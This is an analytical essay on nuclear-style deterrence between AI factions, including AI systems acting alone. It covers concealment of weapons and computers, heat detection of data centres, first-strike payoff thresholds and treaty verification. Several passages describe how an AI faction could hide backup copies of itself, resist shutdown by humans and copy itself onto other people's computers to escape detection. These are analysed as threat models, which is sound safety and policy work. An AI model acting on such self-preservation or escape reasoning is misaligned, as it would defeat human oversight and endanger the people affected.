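At technological maturity, neither side has a lead in AI. If both sides' costs fall tenfold, the missile in Pimpale's example costs $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, so the interceptor still costs ten times as much as the missile.

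Equal technology would not necessarily make the world safer. Gottemoeller expects "risky asymmetries" during the transition, followed by "transparency parity", when every major power can find the others' weapons. In *The Standstill Conundrum* she suggests that equal vulnerability might be stabilising, but she also expects all forces to be on high alert. If each side could destroy the other's whole force by striking first, parity alone would give neither a reason to wait. Each would have to rely on launching its own weapons before the enemy's arrived.

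## Deterrence between AI factions when hiding wins and when finding wins

An AI faction, whether a government that relies on AI or a group of AI systems acting alone, could retaliate only if some of its weapons survived an attack. It would also want to protect its factories, the computers that run its AI systems, and backup copies of those systems.

### What a faction has to hide

| What the faction hides | What can reveal it | What the faction loses if an enemy destroys it |
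|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Very little while they are dormant, but an engine's heat or a radio report once they act | The ability to retaliate |
| Factories | Heat, power lines, deliveries, construction work | The ability to replace what a war destroys |
| Running computers | Heat equal to all the power they use | The ability to plan and give orders |
| Stored copies | Almost nothing | The ability to restore itself |

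A stored copy of an AI is by far the easiest thing for a faction to hide. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a finger. An unplugged drive produces no heat or sound, and a faction could bury thousands of these drives.

A copy can do nothing until it has a computer, a power supply and something to start it. A faction could bury spare chips as well, but replacing them would take an industry that is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the lithography machines those chips require. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today.

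Copies also create a risk for the hider. An enemy who digs one up may be able to run it, look for weaknesses that every other copy shares, and learn where the weapons are. The hider could leave those locations out of its copies, but then a restored copy might not be able to find the weapons.

### Heat from computation

Running computers are harder to hide because they turn practically all their electricity into heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat, E, for each bit of information it erases:

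E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present computers release far more heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 megawatts including networking and other equipment. Together, those chips can perform at most about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations a second, so each operation releases roughly 500 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

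An operation erases more than one bit, but if it erased a thousand, a computer at Landauer's minimum could do the same work while releasing about 300 watts instead of 150 megawatts. In 56 minutes, the ideal one-metre telescope described earlier could detect a 150-megawatt craft at about 1,800 million kilometres, but a 300-watt craft at only about 2.6 million kilometres, not counting the sunlight that craft absorbs.

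Engineers may never get that close to the minimum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, reaching 300 watts would take 28 years. *Reversible* computers, which avoid erasing bits, might in principle release even less heat.

A faction might also prefer to use better chips to do more computing rather than to save power. If it kept using 150 megawatts, it could do about 500,000 times as much work as it could at 300 watts. A faction that hides its computers by running them at low power therefore risks falling behind a rival that openly runs its own at high power.

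### Searching for hidden computers

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. If chips keep improving at the current rate, the amount of computing possible with less than 10 megawatts will grow tenfold every five years.

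The research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

The sea could hide the heat of even a large data centre. A 150-megawatt site would warm the surrounding water by only about 0.1 °C if a current carried 350 tonnes past it every second. Teague and colleagues think a heat-sensing satellite would probably miss such a site unless the water was shallow and calm.

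Building the site would be much harder to conceal. It would need a power cable from shore, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one. Repairs would also be a problem, because many faults need a technician. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheater to prefer an underground site or a disguised factory. Unlike a nuclear submarine, a hidden data centre can stay in one place, so a seeker has years to find it.

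### When a first strike pays

Whether a faction gains by striking depends on its chance of success and on what it values. Let q be the chance that a strike disarms the rival. Let W be the value of victory, L the value of suffering retaliation, and V the value of continued peace. On average, a strike is worth qW + (1 − q)L, which is more than peace is worth if

q > (V − L)/(W − L)

If a faction values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and retaliation at −9, it gains by striking only when its chance of disarming the rival is above 96 percent.

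*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that in a nuclear standoff, the threshold for a first strike rises with the destruction that war would bring. It argues that this restraint disappears in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not credibly threaten a second strike. This assumes that the loser could not keep working weapons hidden, since the winner would then still have to fear retaliation.

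### Factions that can restore themselves

A reader replying to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, argues that AI systems could be much less sensitive to retaliation than people are, because they could spread out their computers and restore destroyed systems from backup. They might accept losing 99 percent of their own side if they destroyed the enemy completely, since the surviving 1 percent could rebuild without opposition.

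The reply is a claim about the value of L in the rule. If hidden backups raise L from −9 to 0, the threshold falls from 96 to 60 percent. If the faction could recover half of what peace was worth to it, L would be 0.3 and the threshold would be 43 percent.

Backups also make the decision more sensitive to the value of peace. If a faction expects its rival to outgrow it, so that peace is worth only 0.3, the threshold drops from 96 to 93 percent when L is −9, but from 60 to 30 percent when L is 0.

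The essay largely accepts this reasoning. Agents that care mainly about the distant future, recover easily or tolerate risk are willing to strike with a smaller lead. Agents that value what they already have are easier to threaten. The essay adds that automation could also make states more willing to strike, because leaders might care less about losing citizens whose labour they no longer need.

The argument is weaker if the rival has hidden backups as well. The attacker cannot count on destroying the rival completely, even if it finds every weapon. It would have to control chips and power supplies indefinitely to keep buried copies from running again. If that lowered the value of victory from 1 to 0.7, the threshold would rise from 60 to 86 percent.

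A third faction would also make retaliation more dangerous. The reply assumes that the survivors face no opposition, but a faction that has lost nearly all its factories and computers would have little defense against a bystander that has lost none, even if backups preserve its software.

Even a 60 percent threshold is hard to reach against well-hidden weapons. If the rival has ten, each hidden independently, the attacker needs a 95 percent chance of finding each one to have a 60 percent chance of finding them all. At the 96 percent threshold, it needs a 99.6 percent chance of finding each one. Backups therefore matter most when the attacker is good at finding weapons.

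### If hiding wins

If weapons can stay hidden, each faction can wait out a crisis without fearing the loss of its ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the winner of a race to AGI would then not rule the world. They are responding to the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones, which they are unsure it could do. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology that hackers cannot reach through a network, and seawater limits how much information about a submarine reaches a sensor. They concede that the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable. The limits on detection support their argument about submarines, at least in the open ocean.

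Hidden weapons may prevent a disarming strike but not a gradual defeat, because a secure deterrent protects only what its owner would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a state with far better AI to win proxy wars, and perhaps to start more of them. The forum essay describes a slower method, in which the stronger side makes a series of demands, none large enough to justify retaliation.

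Concealment also makes agreements harder to check. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a plan for pausing AI development while the world's stock of chips and unused algorithms keeps growing. It warns that one project that secretly broke the pause could have superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a week. This assumes extremely fast progress, but a much slower project could still succeed if inspectors took a year to find it.

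This danger is greatest before technological maturity, when a hidden project might invent a better way to find weapons. At maturity, secret computers could still speed up planning and building but could not change the limits on detection.

Inspectors can also do much of their work without searching. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking every new AI chip from the few factories that make them to a monitored building. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Tracking would work less well once small factories could make good chips, though the factories would still be larger than the computers they supplied.

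### If finding wins

If neither side can hide, each can check that the other is keeping its promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining infrared and other images from satellites or aircraft with inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and might let states make binding commitments.

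Even when a treaty can be verified, both sides need a reason to sign it. Pimpale notes that arms-control treaties have worked only when both sides gave something up, so a state far ahead in AI has little reason to accept limits. This objection is much weaker at technological maturity, when neither side has a technological lead to protect.

Sensors that can check an agreement may also be able to aim weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the resulting fear with a homeowner who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns and would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even between two rational players.

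In the first model in the version that Schelling (1980) included in a later book, peace is worth 1 to each player, attacking alone 0.5, suffering an attack without making one −0.5, and a joint attack 0. Each player has some chance, P, of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both players know it. If both try to keep the peace, each expects a payoff of (1 − P)². A player who deliberately attacks instead expects 0.5(1 − P), so attacking is better only if P is above 50 percent.

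In this model, fear rises abruptly at a threshold. Neither player attacks on purpose below it, and both do above it. The threshold depends on the advantage of surprise. It drops from 50 to 10 percent if attacking alone is worth 0.9 and suffering an attack is worth −0.9. By increasing that advantage, better sensors can push two cautious factions towards war even if neither becomes more hostile.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated how likely an enemy attack has to seem before striking first becomes the better choice. Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, called this probability the *critical risk*. If S is the average value of striking first and D the value of being the victim of a first strike, it is

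(V − S)/(V − D)

Suppose D is −10 and the other values are the same as before. A faction with a 50 percent chance of disarming its rival should strike first only if it thinks the rival is at least 43 percent likely to attack. If its chance of disarming the rival is 90 percent, the critical risk falls to about 6 percent. In calm times, that faction would not strike, because 90 percent is below the 96 percent threshold, but in a crisis even a modest suspicion that the rival will attack could be enough to make it strike.

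Backups do not necessarily reduce this fear. Suppose they raised both L and D to 0, leaving the faction little to fear from either kind of attack. With a 50 percent chance of disarming the rival, its critical risk would fall from 43 to 17 percent, because striking would put much less at risk.

Ellsberg's remedy was to protect retaliatory weapons without making them much better at a first strike, for example by putting them on submarines. By the same reasoning, unprotected missiles near an enemy increase the danger because they threaten the enemy but are easy to destroy. A faction that could no longer hide its weapons would need another way to protect them, such as dispersing them or putting them in very deep tunnels.

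In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) describes an extreme case called "safe first strike". He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other weapons over a wide area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, and mutual fear could easily have started an all-out war.

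All three conditions matter, because transparent oceans would not by themselves make a first strike safe against a victim that could launch on warning. AI systems could decide to launch in seconds, which would help a faction whose weapons are easy to find but leave almost no time to discover a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

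Some visibility can reassure both sides. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling on a paradox that the physicist Leo Szilard pointed out. A state might want to protect foreign spies, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that the state is not preparing a surprise attack.

Factions could look for ways to share that kind of evidence without revealing where their weapons are. Inspectors checking a treaty usually need a count of the weapons, not the current positions that a disarming strike would require. They could count missile launchers as they left the factory, or submarines when they returned to port, without learning where they went afterwards. This works only if sensors cannot track the weapons continuously. Otherwise, the factions would have to agree to limit the sensors or the weapons that could exploit them.

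### If only inert things can hide

The physics suggests that factories and most running computers are visible, while dormant weapons and stored copies are not. Each side could then destroy the other's industry but could not be sure of preventing retaliation.

On Earth, dormant weapons might be enough for deterrence. A missile in a sealed capsule on the seabed needs no crew and can reach its target within minutes of receiving an order. In space, retaliation would be slower and easier to see. A weapon hidden 4.5 million kilometres from its target would take about five days to arrive at 10 kilometres a second. Its engine would reveal the launch, giving the defender days to intercept it. The hider would need either many such weapons or closer ones, which small telescopes could find more easily.

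A faction must also be able to order retaliation after an attack. If the attack destroys all its running computers, its weapons need instructions in advance or a small computer of their own. A very capable computer running at Landauer's limit might give off only a few watts of heat. An AI system that travels with a weapon could check whether an attack had happened, but the faction would have to trust it with the decision to retaliate.

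Goldstein and Salib discuss a simpler arrangement, a *dead hand* that fires automatically if it stops receiving a coded signal. The risk of an accidental launch depends on how many missed signals trigger it. Suppose each of 100 weapons receives an hourly signal, misses one in a hundred at random, and fires after three misses in a row. The chance of at least one accidental launch in a year is about 58 percent. If the weapons fire only after six misses in a row, the chance falls to less than one in a million, and retaliation starts only three hours later.

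That calculation fails if a solar storm or a broken transmitter silences every signal at once. Making the weapons wait a week would help with short failures. An enemy could use that week to search for them, though it would probably find very few if they are inert.

Dormant weapons can destroy a rival's factories and computers but not its buried copies, so the mixed outcome makes retaliation almost certain but less damaging. If L were −1, the threshold for attacking would be an 80 percent chance of finding all the hidden weapons. A faction with hundreds of them could still deter an attack, because the attacker's chance of finding them all would be far lower.

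### Where factions may differ from states

A state knows roughly where its enemy is, but two AI factions might run in the same data centres, depend on the same power grid and have supporters in the same cities. Retaliating could then destroy a faction's own computers. The faction might need weapons that damage software instead of buildings, and a hidden missile submarine would be of little use.

Rendall and colleagues describe such a case between humans and AI. People might fear that AI systems were about to become more powerful than them, while the AI systems expected people to shut them down. Each side might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. The AI side might hide by copying itself onto other people's computers, where the limits on telescopes and sonar hardly matter.

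Each faction would also find it difficult to know what the other could do. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count, and Rendall and colleagues call present methods of measurement imprecise and often wrong. A faction could misjudge its own chance of success and its rival's. Cyberattacks might also have disabled some of its weapons without its knowledge.

A faction's values may be unfamiliar as well. One that cared about the people living under it would be about as easy to deter as a state. One that cared only about a distant goal might not mind losing its factories but be very afraid of losing control over the future. A rival could threaten that goal without hidden weapons by helping a third faction win. But a threat works only if the rival knows what the faction values, and a faction has good reason to misrepresent its values.

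Security doesn't always require threatening to destroy an attacker. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from racing for dominance by being ready to sabotage any rival AI project that becomes too threatening. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Teague and colleagues point out that it depends on being able to locate the rival's computers.

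Sabotage is therefore more promising now than it would be at technological maturity. A project that needs 150 megawatts and a large building is hard to hide. If a computer with the same computing power gave off only 300 watts, a faction could hide it in an ordinary house.
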